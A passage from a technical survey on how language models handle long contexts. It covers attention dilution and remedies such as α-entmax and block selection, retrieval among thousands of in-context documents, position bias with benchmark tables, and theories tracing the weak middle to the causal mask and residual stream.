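Existing methods don't all follow this rule. Chen and colleagues list a factor of $\ln n$ for Qwen and $(\ln n)^2$ for YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. Other theories recommend $\sqrt{\ln n}$. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how many competitors score close to the maximum. For example, if scores are independent draws from a bell curve, the highest scores rise further above the rest as the text grows, so a smaller correction is enough.

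A factor based on length alone also doesn't account for how sharp a head already is. Veličković and colleagues instead lower the temperature when a head's entropy is high. In their test with 1,024 items, this raised accuracy from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent. The small gain makes sense, because sharpening shifts more weight to whichever item already scores highest, which makes the error worse when that item is the wrong one.

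### Giving most tokens no weight

Another remedy is to let a head ignore tokens completely. The function α-entmax replaces softmax with

$$\alpha_{ij} = \big[(a-1)\,s_{ij} - \tau\big]_+^{\,1/(a-1)},$$

where $a$ is the parameter that gives the function its name, $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero, and $\tau$ is a threshold chosen for each query so that the weights sum to one. As $a$ approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. Larger values produce more zeros.

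If two tokens score 2 and 1.8 while 1,000 others score 0.5, α-entmax with $\alpha = 2$ sets the threshold at 1.4. The first two tokens get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the others get exactly zero. Adding a million more tokens that score 0.5 doesn't change these weights. Softmax would give the top token only 0.4 per cent of the weight even with just the original 1,000. But α-entmax still spreads the weight thinly if the number of tokens above the threshold keeps growing.

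Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, combined α-entmax with a scaling factor that each head learns separately. The scaling matters because a fixed threshold can exclude too much when many tokens are relevant. Small models trained to recall associated items in 64-token sequences were still 95.3 per cent accurate at 65,000 tokens. In a separate language model with 120 million parameters, the heads learned clearly different scalings, and a plain $\ln n$ rule described many of them poorly.

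A model saves little work if it computes every attention score and then discards most of them, so large models usually select blocks of text first. The model compares the query with a short summary of each block and applies softmax only within the blocks that score best. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open model family that uses two forms of compressed attention for contexts of up to a million tokens, mainly for efficiency.

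Most block methods select a fixed number of blocks, however many are relevant. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) uses α-entmax instead, so the number can vary with the query. In the paper's tests, the method was about as accurate as full attention while skipping 75 per cent of the text, and it ran up to 3.3 times as fast as a highly optimised version of full attention.

Hu and colleagues compared this method with two that read a fixed number of blocks, Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and HiLS. All the models in the table used the same position encoding, a variant of RoPE without the slowest rotations. The last two columns show accuracy at retrieving a single hidden fact.

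| Attention method | Change in entropy from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens (nats) | Block with the fact ranked first at 64,000 tokens (%) | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens (%) | Accuracy at 128,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 2.64 | – | 75 | 0 |
| Full softmax, lengthened queries | 1.31 | – | 100 | 98 |
| DashAttention | 1.38 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| NSA | 0.31 | 10 | 25 | 9 |
| HiLS | 0.20 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

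NSA's entropy stayed almost constant, but it still failed because it usually ranked other blocks above the needed one. Selecting blocks limits how many tokens compete in the softmax, but the selector must then find the right block among more candidates as the context grows. The poor results for DashAttention don't contradict its developers' results, which came from adapting larger pretrained models to it, not from testing small models far beyond their training length.

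Position causes a separate problem. With ordinary RoPE, the accuracy of both HiLS and full attention fell from 100 per cent at 8,000 tokens to 0 at 16,000. Doubling the length adds at most 0.7 to the lead a token needs, so dilution is unlikely to have caused the sudden drop. Hu and colleagues attribute it to slow RoPE rotations reaching angles that never occurred in training. YaRN, which stretches these rotations and sharpens the scores, restored accuracy at 16,000 tokens to 99 per cent with full attention and 100 per cent with HiLS.

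### Finding one document among 10,000

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to search a collection of documents held in its context. Each document is labelled with a random four-digit code, and the model answers a query by writing the code of the right document. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

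The comparison model is a dense retriever trained from the same base model. It turns the query and each document into vectors and picks the document whose vector is closest to the query's. The documents are therefore ranked against each other but never share a softmax. The table gives results on web search questions.

| Documents | Right document's share of the layer-19 output | Queries where some layer-19 head ranks it first (%) | BlockSearch accuracy (%) | Dense retriever accuracy (%) |
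|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51 | 43.8 | 52.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33 | 18.8 | 38.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

The model settles on the first digit of its answer at layer 19. The share in the second column is the length of the vector that the right document contributes, divided by the length of the layer's whole attention output. This share fell to about a hundredth, while the whole output became only 36 per cent shorter. The layer still wrote a substantial update to the residual stream, but almost all of it came from the wrong documents.

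Gollapudi and colleagues diagnose attention dilution. Their diagnosis fits the gap between the heads' rankings and the model's answers at intermediate sizes. With 5,000 documents, at least one head ranked the right document first for 33 per cent of queries, but the model named it for only 18.8 per cent.

Dilution can explain only part of the decline. Adding tokens with lower scores reduces a document's weight but can't change its rank, and at 10,000 documents hardly any head still ranked the right one first. The dense retriever also lost most of its accuracy, because the larger collections contained many documents chosen for their resemblance to the right ones. The harder search accounts for much of the decline, and dilution better explains the remaining gap between the two systems.

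Two changes that improved accuracy support this interpretation. Scaling the scores with $\ln n$ raised BlockSearch's accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2 to about 17 per cent. Keeping only the 256 documents that scored best in layer 16 raised it to 18.8 per cent, and both changes together brought it to about 20 per cent, level with the dense retriever. On questions that require facts from Wikipedia, the selection step alone raised accuracy from 0.5 to 78.5 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for the dense retriever.

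Adding a learned term to the softmax denominator, as gpt-oss does, raised accuracy on the web search questions only to 2.5 per cent. The term lets a head output less when nothing matches, but it doesn't change the ratio of the right document's weight to the other documents' weights.

With $\ln n$ scaling, retrieval improved greatly, but the right document's weight in layer 19 remained small, rising from 0.18 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Storing the keys and values of the whole collection also takes roughly a thousand times as much memory as a dense index, and training only for retrieval reduced the model's general ability.

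### Training attention on the content

Fine-tuning can redirect attention without changing softmax. In *FocuSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) use "dilution" more broadly to mean attention lost to sinks and favoured positions as well as to a growing number of competing tokens. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning on long examples reinforces the problem, because a model learns little from content it barely attends to.

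For each training example, FocuSFT first updates a small set of extra parameters twice to adapt the model to that text. It then updates the main model with these parameters in place and discards them. During training, prompt tokens can also attend to later prompt tokens, so the first token is no longer the only one that every prompt token can attend to.

Pei and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, using 3,000 multi-step conversations of up to 4,096 tokens. Attention from the response to the content of the prompt was 41.4 per cent, up from 13.5 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, and the sink's share was 0.06 per cent, down from 30.1 per cent. These figures come from a single 4,096-token example with the training mask in place. In use, the model uses the ordinary causal mask, so its attention may differ.

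The improvement in accuracy is better established. On BABILong, a benchmark of questions about facts hidden in long stories, FocuSFT scored 84.4 per cent at 4,000 tokens, compared with 70.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. At 32,000 tokens, the scores were 42.8 and 33.2. Most of the gain came from the temporary parameters, which raised the score at 4,000 tokens to 82.4 per cent with the causal mask left unchanged. Changing only the mask lowered the score to 65.4. Training took 1.71 times as long, although the finished model runs at its normal speed. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy on questions that needed only one fact fell from 57 to 52 per cent.

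### When the other text is blank or hidden

If dilution explains poor performance on long texts, removing the competing tokens should fix it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with short problems split into two parts. The information needed for the answer came first, the question came last, and irrelevant essays filled the space between.

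They also tested whether the models could still find the information by asking them to repeat it word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B repeated 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, as well as it did without filler, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2 per cent. Because the repetition test was separate from the problem-solving test, it doesn't show whether the model retrieved the text while answering.

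Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blanks. Losses were mostly smaller but still reached 48 per cent for Llama on a simple addition task. When they moved the blanks to the beginning, so that the information came right before the question, Llama still lost up to 20 per cent and Mistral-7B up to 17 per cent.

Finally, they masked the filler so that no later token could attend to it. The remaining tokens kept their distant positions, but softmax normalized over only as many tokens as in the short version. The table shows the effect of 30,000 masked tokens.

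| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler (%) | Change (points) | Mistral-7B, no filler (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Masked tokens contribute nothing to the softmax denominator, so dilution by the filler can't have caused these losses. But the experiment doesn't isolate length, because it leaves a large jump in position between the information and the question, which could also explain them. Putting blanks at the beginning rules out this explanation by removing the jump, but it brings back thousands of competing tokens, so dilution is possible again.

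Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the masking itself causes the loss, because models never encounter such jumps in training. Liu reproduced the loss on MMLU with two other models, then ran a retrieval test with a control that Du and colleagues had not used. The model had to recall a secret code from a text filled with random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96 to 99 per cent of these questions correctly when the filler was visible, but only 48 to 54 per cent when it was masked.

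In this test, 32,000 tokens of visible filler therefore barely reduced performance. This is possible despite dilution if the model has learned to score relevant tokens far enough above filler at context lengths within its trained range. The result also means that performance losses under masking are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary text of the same length.

Blank space was also a poor control. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 per cent without filler and 57.5 per cent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but 36.0 per cent with the same amount of blank space. Liu has no MMLU results for neutral text beyond that length, so it is still unclear whether long but harmless text impairs reasoning.

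Accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent when Liu filled the text with statements in the same format as the secret code. Statements that gave a different code for the same item caused nearly all of the drop. Statements about other items had little effect, although Liu could test them separately only in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

Part of this loss comes from contradictions in the text rather than from attention. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives a different number, nothing in the text shows which is right. Texts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average, so no reader could have answered reliably.

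Across 126,473 trials with five models, the attention that eight selected heads gave to the correct statement explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in the loss. The logarithm of the text's length explained 2 to 8 per cent. In texts without contradictions, attention explained only 2 to 10 per cent. Liu didn't alter the attention, so a third factor could have affected both the attention and the answer. The models in this analysis had at most 3 billion parameters.

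Du and colleagues proposed a remedy that works whatever the cause. They asked the model to copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from that copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the context, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. The method helps only if the model can find the relevant information.

### Larger and newer models

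Blank tokens lowered the scores of larger commercial models less, with one exception. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o's score did not fall on the addition task and fell 1.0 point on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0's score on school mathematics rose 6.2 points. But the MMLU score of a Claude model of the same generation fell 67.6 points.

Such models have since improved, but at least one later model still searched a very large context poorly. Gollapudi and colleagues gave their web search test to Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model they had not trained for the task. Its accuracy fell from 95.0 per cent with 500 documents to 16.2 per cent with 10,000. The accuracy of MSA-4B, a smaller model built for contexts of many millions of tokens, fell from 93.8 to 16.0 per cent, though its developers reported near-perfect scores on tests that involved finding a single hidden fact.

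Both results are close to the dense retriever's 20.2 per cent, so the similarity of the documents may explain most of the decline. Newer models have overtaken Gemini-3-flash, so its score is weak evidence about the best systems at the end of 2026. Outside researchers also can't measure attention inside a closed model, so it's hard to tell whether dilution contributes to its errors.

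## How well models use the beginning, middle and end of a context

A language model may find a fact in one part of a text but miss it when it appears in another part of a text of the same length. Researchers call this position bias. A model shows primacy when it uses material at the start better, and recency when it uses material at the end better. A model with both is least accurate when the fact is in the middle, so a plot of its accuracy against the fact's position is U-shaped.

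### One answer among 20 documents

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) made the U-shaped curve widely known. The researchers gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and a search system had picked the others because they were closely related to the question. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions. They also tested the models with no passages and with only the right one.

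The table shows accuracy in per cent with 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens of text for most of the models.

| Model | No passages | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
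| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the clearest curve. When the answer was in the tenth passage, the model did slightly worse than with no passages. In Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, accuracy varied by less than 5 points with the answer's position, and adding other passages lowered it far more than a bad position did. LongChat-13B was much more accurate when the answer was in the first passage, and its accuracy hardly recovered when the answer was at the end.

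The models still did worse when the relevant passage was in the middle, even after Liu and colleagues shuffled the other passages or replaced them with random ones that were easier to rule out. GPT-4, which they tested on 500 of the questions, scored higher than the other models but had the same weakness. The smallest Llama-2 model did better only when the passage was at the end, while the two larger ones did better when it was at either end.

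A second task tested retrieval without requiring the models to understand language. The models read 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every position, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 45.6 per cent at its worst position. It scored 100 per cent when the researchers stated the requested identifier before the list as well as after it. Putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages barely changed the results on that task.

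### Separating position from content

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to attend to the right passage or attended to it but failed to use it. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured attention in the 20-passage test, using the open model Vicuna-7B. It averaged the attention weights on each passage's tokens, over all heads and layers, just before the model began its answer.

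Documents near both ends received the most attention, even after the researchers shuffled them, so their content couldn't explain the pattern. But content mattered too. The tenth document received more attention when it contained the answer than when the documents were in random order. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treated the attention $A$ that a document $d$ receives at position $k$ as a sum:

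$$A(d,k) = r(d) + b(k) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $r(d)$ is the document's relevance to the question and $b(k)$ is the effect of its position.

If the attention a document gets is the sum of an effect of its position and an effect of the document itself, two patterns should appear when the same documents are moved through different positions. First, if one document gets more attention in third place than in twelfth, other documents should too, which held for 83 per cent of the pairs compared. Second, if one document gets more attention than another in one position, it should also do so in other positions, which held for 72 per cent. Chance would give about 50 per cent in both tests, so the sum is a useful approximation but not an exact description.

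To remove the effect of position, the researchers measured how much attention a dummy document received in each place and subtracted it:

$$A(d,k) - A(\text{dummy},k) \approx r(d) - r(\text{dummy}).$$

Subtracting the dummy's attention from that of a document in the same position cancels the position term. The dummy's relevance is the same each time, so the differences rank the documents by relevance. Suppose the first document receives 9 units of attention and the tenth receives 5. If the dummy receives 8 in first place and 2 in tenth, the differences are 1 and 3, so the tenth document ranks higher.

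With the right document in the middle of 20, ranking by raw attention put it in the top three 20.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a random ranking. Subtracting the effect of position raised the figure to 68.3 per cent. The model's attention did distinguish the right document from the others, but the effect of position hid most of the difference.

Hsieh and colleagues then changed the attention weights while the model answered, giving each document a share of attention based on its estimated relevance. When the answer was in the middle, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points across two models and two sets of questions. Overall, it rose in 22 of 24 comparisons, including many where the answer wasn't in the middle. This is better evidence that the distribution of attention affects the answer than a correlation would be. But it doesn't show how much of the original loss in accuracy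 came from position, because the method also gives extra weight to documents that seem relevant.

### Accuracy, attention and sensitivity

A claim that a model "neglects the middle" of its context can be about its accuracy, its attention or its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the content at a given position changes). These three can vary with position in different ways in the same model.

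Accuracy by position shows whether a model succeeds at a task, which is what most users care about. But it also depends on how hard the task is and what the model learned in training. GPT-3.5-Turbo could answer more than half of the questions from the question alone. On a very easy task, accuracy can be close to 100 per cent at every position even if the model processes some positions much better than others. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy can't isolate how much importance individual layers give to each position.

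Attention by position shows where heads read from, but a token with a high weight doesn't necessarily contribute much. A peak at the start may partly be an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* compared four very small models and found that the share of attention on the first token changed independently of the "recency gap", which is accuracy for facts in the last quarter of the context minus accuracy for facts in the first quarter.

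Models that give the evidence more attention are sometimes also more accurate. *LongCrafter* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on several datasets and tested them with the document containing the answer at five positions among 20 documents. Models trained on its own dataset were almost perfectly accurate at every position, and they gave the evidence more attention than models trained on the other datasets did. With one of the other datasets, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to about 40 per cent as the evidence moved towards the end, the opposite of a recency effect. Since training changed attention and accuracy together, the comparison can't show that one caused the other.

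The position of a text in the context can influence a model without changing its final answer. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) measured this influence with a score that detects shifts too small to change the answer. The models were given ten film reviews, nine positive and one negative. In all four model sizes tested, the negative review had significantly more influence when it came first or last than when it was in the middle.

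*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence in the first, fourth, seventh or tenth of ten slots, with neutral text in the others. In four of the model configurations, including Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning, the evidence changed the model's estimated probability more in the first slot than it did on average in the later ones. In one of the four, the evidence had as much effect in the last slot as in the first, so comparing only those two slots would have shown no difference.

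A model can be highly sensitive to a passage and still use it poorly, because the passage can change the answer for the worse. When the order of the evidence doesn't matter, a model should be equally sensitive to the same evidence wherever it appears. It should largely ignore the other passages if only one contains the answer, and be sensitive to that one.

### The same tests on newer models

On the 20-document test, position now makes little difference to the best models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 for *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, with 500 questions per language from a different collection. The table compares the gap between the best and worst positions in their English results with the gaps in earlier tests. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the two models listed for 2025 in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, using questions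 from the same source as the 2023 experiment.

| Model | Year of test | Best position minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | 22.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 2025 | 16.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 2025 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2026 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2026 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 2.1 |

With 500 questions, a gap of 2.1 points is about ten answers, so much of it could be due to chance. The change in questions may explain part of the improvement since 2023, but probably not all of a fall in the gap from 22 points to about 2. The 2026 models answered without extended reasoning, and Li and colleagues report that models that reason at length show almost no position bias. The gaps were larger in some other languages. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 6.2 points and GPT-5.2's by only 1.2.

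Training can remove most of the U-shaped curve, even in an older model. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to answer as it did when the right document came first, wherever that document appeared. Before training, its accuracy ranged from 60.7 to 72.5 per cent depending on the document's position. After training, it ranged from 70.5 to 73.3 per cent.

Strong models also learned some time ago to find a single hidden sentence reliably. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 found such a sentence every time, wherever it was in a context of a million tokens. The earlier Claude 2.1 found only 27 per cent of such sentences in long texts, and did much better when the sentence was near the top or bottom.

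Other recent tests still find that models use information in the middle of a context less well. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), models generally checked claims more accurately when the evidence was near either end of the prompt, though position mattered less for Qwen3-32B than for the Llama models. *MGAL* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on long documents in several languages. Accuracy was lowest in the middle on tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best there when they had to fill in a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes this to superficial cues, such as connecting words, rather than better understanding.

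### When the question itself is in the middle

The largest recent effects appear when researchers move the task instead of the evidence. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a long text. The rest of the text consisted of similar problems, with worked solutions in one version and without answers in another. The table gives accuracy in per cent for 50 problems per condition.

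| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

The last four models are newer releases. Three of them did well on the solved problems, but all four did much worse in the middle of unsolved ones, even in the shorter text.

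In many of these failures, the models seem to have answered the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues tested five older models and found that when the target problem was in the middle, 76 per cent of wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22 per cent when it was at the end. When they replaced the surrounding problems with news and encyclopedia text, three of the five models were nearly as accurate in the middle as at the end, with a gap of no more than 4 points even at 64,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B still lost 30 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may be a better description than position bias. They didn't test the start of the text, so their results can't show whether models use both ends better than the middle or only favour the most recent text.

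### How full the context window is

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how much of a model's context window, the longest text it can process, the test fills. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They put a short relevant passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and filled between 6 and 100 per cent of each window. If $F$, $M$ and $L$ are the accuracies at the first, middle and last positions, their measure of a weak middle is

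$$(F-M)+(L-M)$$

when both differences are positive, and zero otherwise. Accuracies of 80, 60 and 90 per cent would give 50 points.

Models used the middle of the text less well than the start and end when the text filled up to about half of the context window. The effect was strongest when the window was around 38 per cent full for questions whose answer was stated outright, and 25 per cent full for questions that required combining statements. In fuller windows, the end kept its advantage but the U-shaped curve disappeared, because performance at the start got worse rather than because the middle improved. Llama-3-70B, for example, did best with the passage at the end of a full window, worse with it in the middle and worst with it at the start.

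*HELMET* (2024) tested models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. They generally favoured material near the end, and in long texts they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. But the favoured position can vary by model. *MMLongBench* (2025) tested models that process images and text, and on one task at 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-72B favoured the end while InternVL3-8B favoured the start.

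The share of the window that a text fills is also hard to separate from the text's length. Within any one model, both increase together, so the case for a threshold at half the window depends on comparing six models that differ in other ways. A nearly empty window doesn't guarantee that a model will use the middle poorly, since current models with large windows show almost no position effect on the 20-document test.

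### Shared wording and several facts

A model can often find a passage because it repeats words from the question. The NoLiMa benchmark removes most of this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. This makes the passage harder to find, but there is little evidence that the effect is especially strong in the middle of a context. According to Veseli and colleagues, NoLiMa's developers found worse performance in the middle at only one of the many lengths they tested. Conversely, the random identifiers used in 2023 matched the request exactly, and some models still missed them in the middle.

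When an answer depends on several facts, the distance between them also matters. *Needle Threading* (2024) found that models retrieved several items more easily when they were close together, though the length of the text had a much larger effect than the items' position or number. Wang and colleagues, drawing on *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), add that the order of the documents matters. They treat the first position as best for a single document and the last two as best for a pair that the model has to combine.

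The position of facts in a context seems to affect how well models find them more than how well models reason about them. Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a simpler question about a fact needed to answer it. Llama-3.3-70B answered 74 per cent of the reasoning questions correctly when it also got the simpler question right, and 35 per cent when it didn't. When it got the simpler question right, its reasoning accuracy hardly depended on position.

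Finding a fact near the end of a text is also different from identifying an item by its position from the end. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for items by their place in a short list. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27 per cent of the time when asked for the second-to-last of four letters. With 20 items, Qwen3.5-9B was 83.9 per cent accurate when counting from the start but 16.1 per cent when counting from the end.

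### Whether to rearrange the text

*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found that putting a search system's top results in the positions a model favours worked no better than shuffling the passages. For more than 60 per cent of queries, the top ten results included at least one highly distracting passage. A favoured position makes misleading passages more influential as well as useful ones, so the benefits and losses largely cancelled out.

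Models' weaker use of the middle of a context is no reason to delete it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that models can still use material that is hard for them to use, and that cutting the middle removes the answer if the answer is there. The weakness also doesn't extend to every kind of content. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), models followed fewer of their instructions as the list grew to ten, but they generally followed those in the middle as often as the first and last.

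## Whether the weak middle comes from architecture or from training

Language models often use the middle of a context less well than its ends, and there are two main explanations. The first is that the architecture gives the middle less influence on the output, even before training. The second is that models learn this pattern because their training tasks depend more on the start or end of a text. Both could be partly right, because, as with attention sinks, an effect that exists before training can still change with the training data.

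### Counting routes through the causal mask

Information from an early token can reach the last token directly or through the tokens in between. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses these routes in a model with attention layers but no residual stream. In each layer, the causal mask only lets information stay at its position or move to a later one.

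Suppose a model has two layers and reads four tokens, and every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After the first layer, the first token's information can be at any of the four positions, so it has four routes to the fourth position. The second token has three routes, the third has two and the fourth has one.

To find each token's influence, we also need the weights along these routes. After the first layer, the first position contains only the first token's information. That token makes up half of the mixture at the second position, a third at the third and a quarter at the fourth. In the second layer, the last token takes a quarter of its input from each position, so the first token's share of the result is

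$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)\approx 0.52.$$

The other three tokens have shares of 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. With a single layer, all four shares would be 0.25. The first token's larger share comes from the mask and the second layer, regardless of what the tokens mean.

The first token's advantage grows with depth. Its share is 99.7 per cent after ten layers of even attention. Wu and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100 per cent as layers are added, even when the attention weights are uneven, as long as the model's matrices stay within certain bounds. The result depends on softmax never giving a visible token a weight of exactly zero. At every layer, some of the last token's content therefore comes from the first position, which can attend only to itself.

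Sliding-window attention slows this process but doesn't stop it. If the first several tokens can all attend to each other, the influence ends up spread over that whole group.

Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against the early tokens. One of these, ALiBi, lowers each attention score by a fixed amount $m$ for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that after $t+1$ layers, the influence of a token $x$ places back is, up to bounded factors, proportional to

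$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}.$$

The first factor counts the routes and the second penalizes distance. Their product is largest at about $x = t/(e^m-1)$. With $m = 0.1$, that is about 190 tokens back for $t = 20$ and 380 for $t = 40$. In a text of 1,000 tokens, influence would then peak partway through and be lower at both ends, which is the opposite of a weak middle.

### Adding the residual stream

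The route-counting model has no way to produce a U-shaped curve. It leaves out the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward past every attention layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include it by treating each layer as a mixture,

$$R = (1-\lambda)I + \lambda A .$$

Here $A$ is the table of attention weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, and $\lambda$ is the share of the layer's result that comes from attention. If $\lambda$ is one half in the two-layer example, a quarter of the result bypasses both attention layers, half passes through one, and a quarter passes through both. The last token's share rises from 0.06 to 0.39 because a quarter of the result is now that token's original vector.

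The table shows the influence of each of the four tokens on the last position, with even attention throughout.

| Layers | Share from attention (%) | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The second and fourth rows are U-shaped, but the third is not, because hardly any of the last token's original vector remains after ten layers with an attention share of one half. A residual stream therefore doesn't guarantee a U shape. The shape depends on attention's total contribution across all layers.

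Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a general version of this for infinitely deep models. Later tokens keep some influence if the attention shares of all the layers add up to a finite total, but if the total is infinite, the first token ends up with all the influence. They also show that, under a condition that nearly holds in the models they tested, the causal mask shifts influence towards the start with each added layer. Stronger residual connections shift it towards the end, as do position encodings that favour recent tokens.

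Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives an exact formula for even attention in a long text. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the text's length, and let $H$ be the number of layers. The influence on the final token is then

$$\rho(x) = (1-\lambda)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\lambda^r(1-\lambda)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln \frac1x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}.$$

$r$ is the number of layers in which information passed through attention. The first term is a spike at the final token, which comes from information that never passed through attention. Every other term is flat or falls from the start of the text to the end.

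As Herasimchyk and colleagues point out, the rise at the end is therefore only one token wide. Influence is lowest just before the final token, not in the middle. In the 20-document test, the question comes after the documents, so the final token isn't part of any document. A spike there can't explain why a model uses the last document better than the tenth.

Chowdhury also describes the middle as a dead zone whose influence shrinks with depth $H$ as $1/(H-1)!$. This holds for the formula without the residual stream, where a token halfway through the text would have about $10^{-26}$ of an even share with 24 layers. With a residual stream and an attention share of one half, the full formula gives about $10^{-4}$, because information can bypass many of the attention layers, so the middle is still weak but much less so.

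### Checking the theory on trained models

To apply their theory to real models, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how much attention contributes in each layer. They calculated its share from the lengths of the residual stream before the layer, the attention update and their sum:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert x + a\rVert + \lVert a\rVert - \lVert x\rVert}{2\lVert x + a\rVert}.$$

If the update $a$ is a tenth as long as the stream $x$ and perpendicular to it, attention's share is about 5 per cent.

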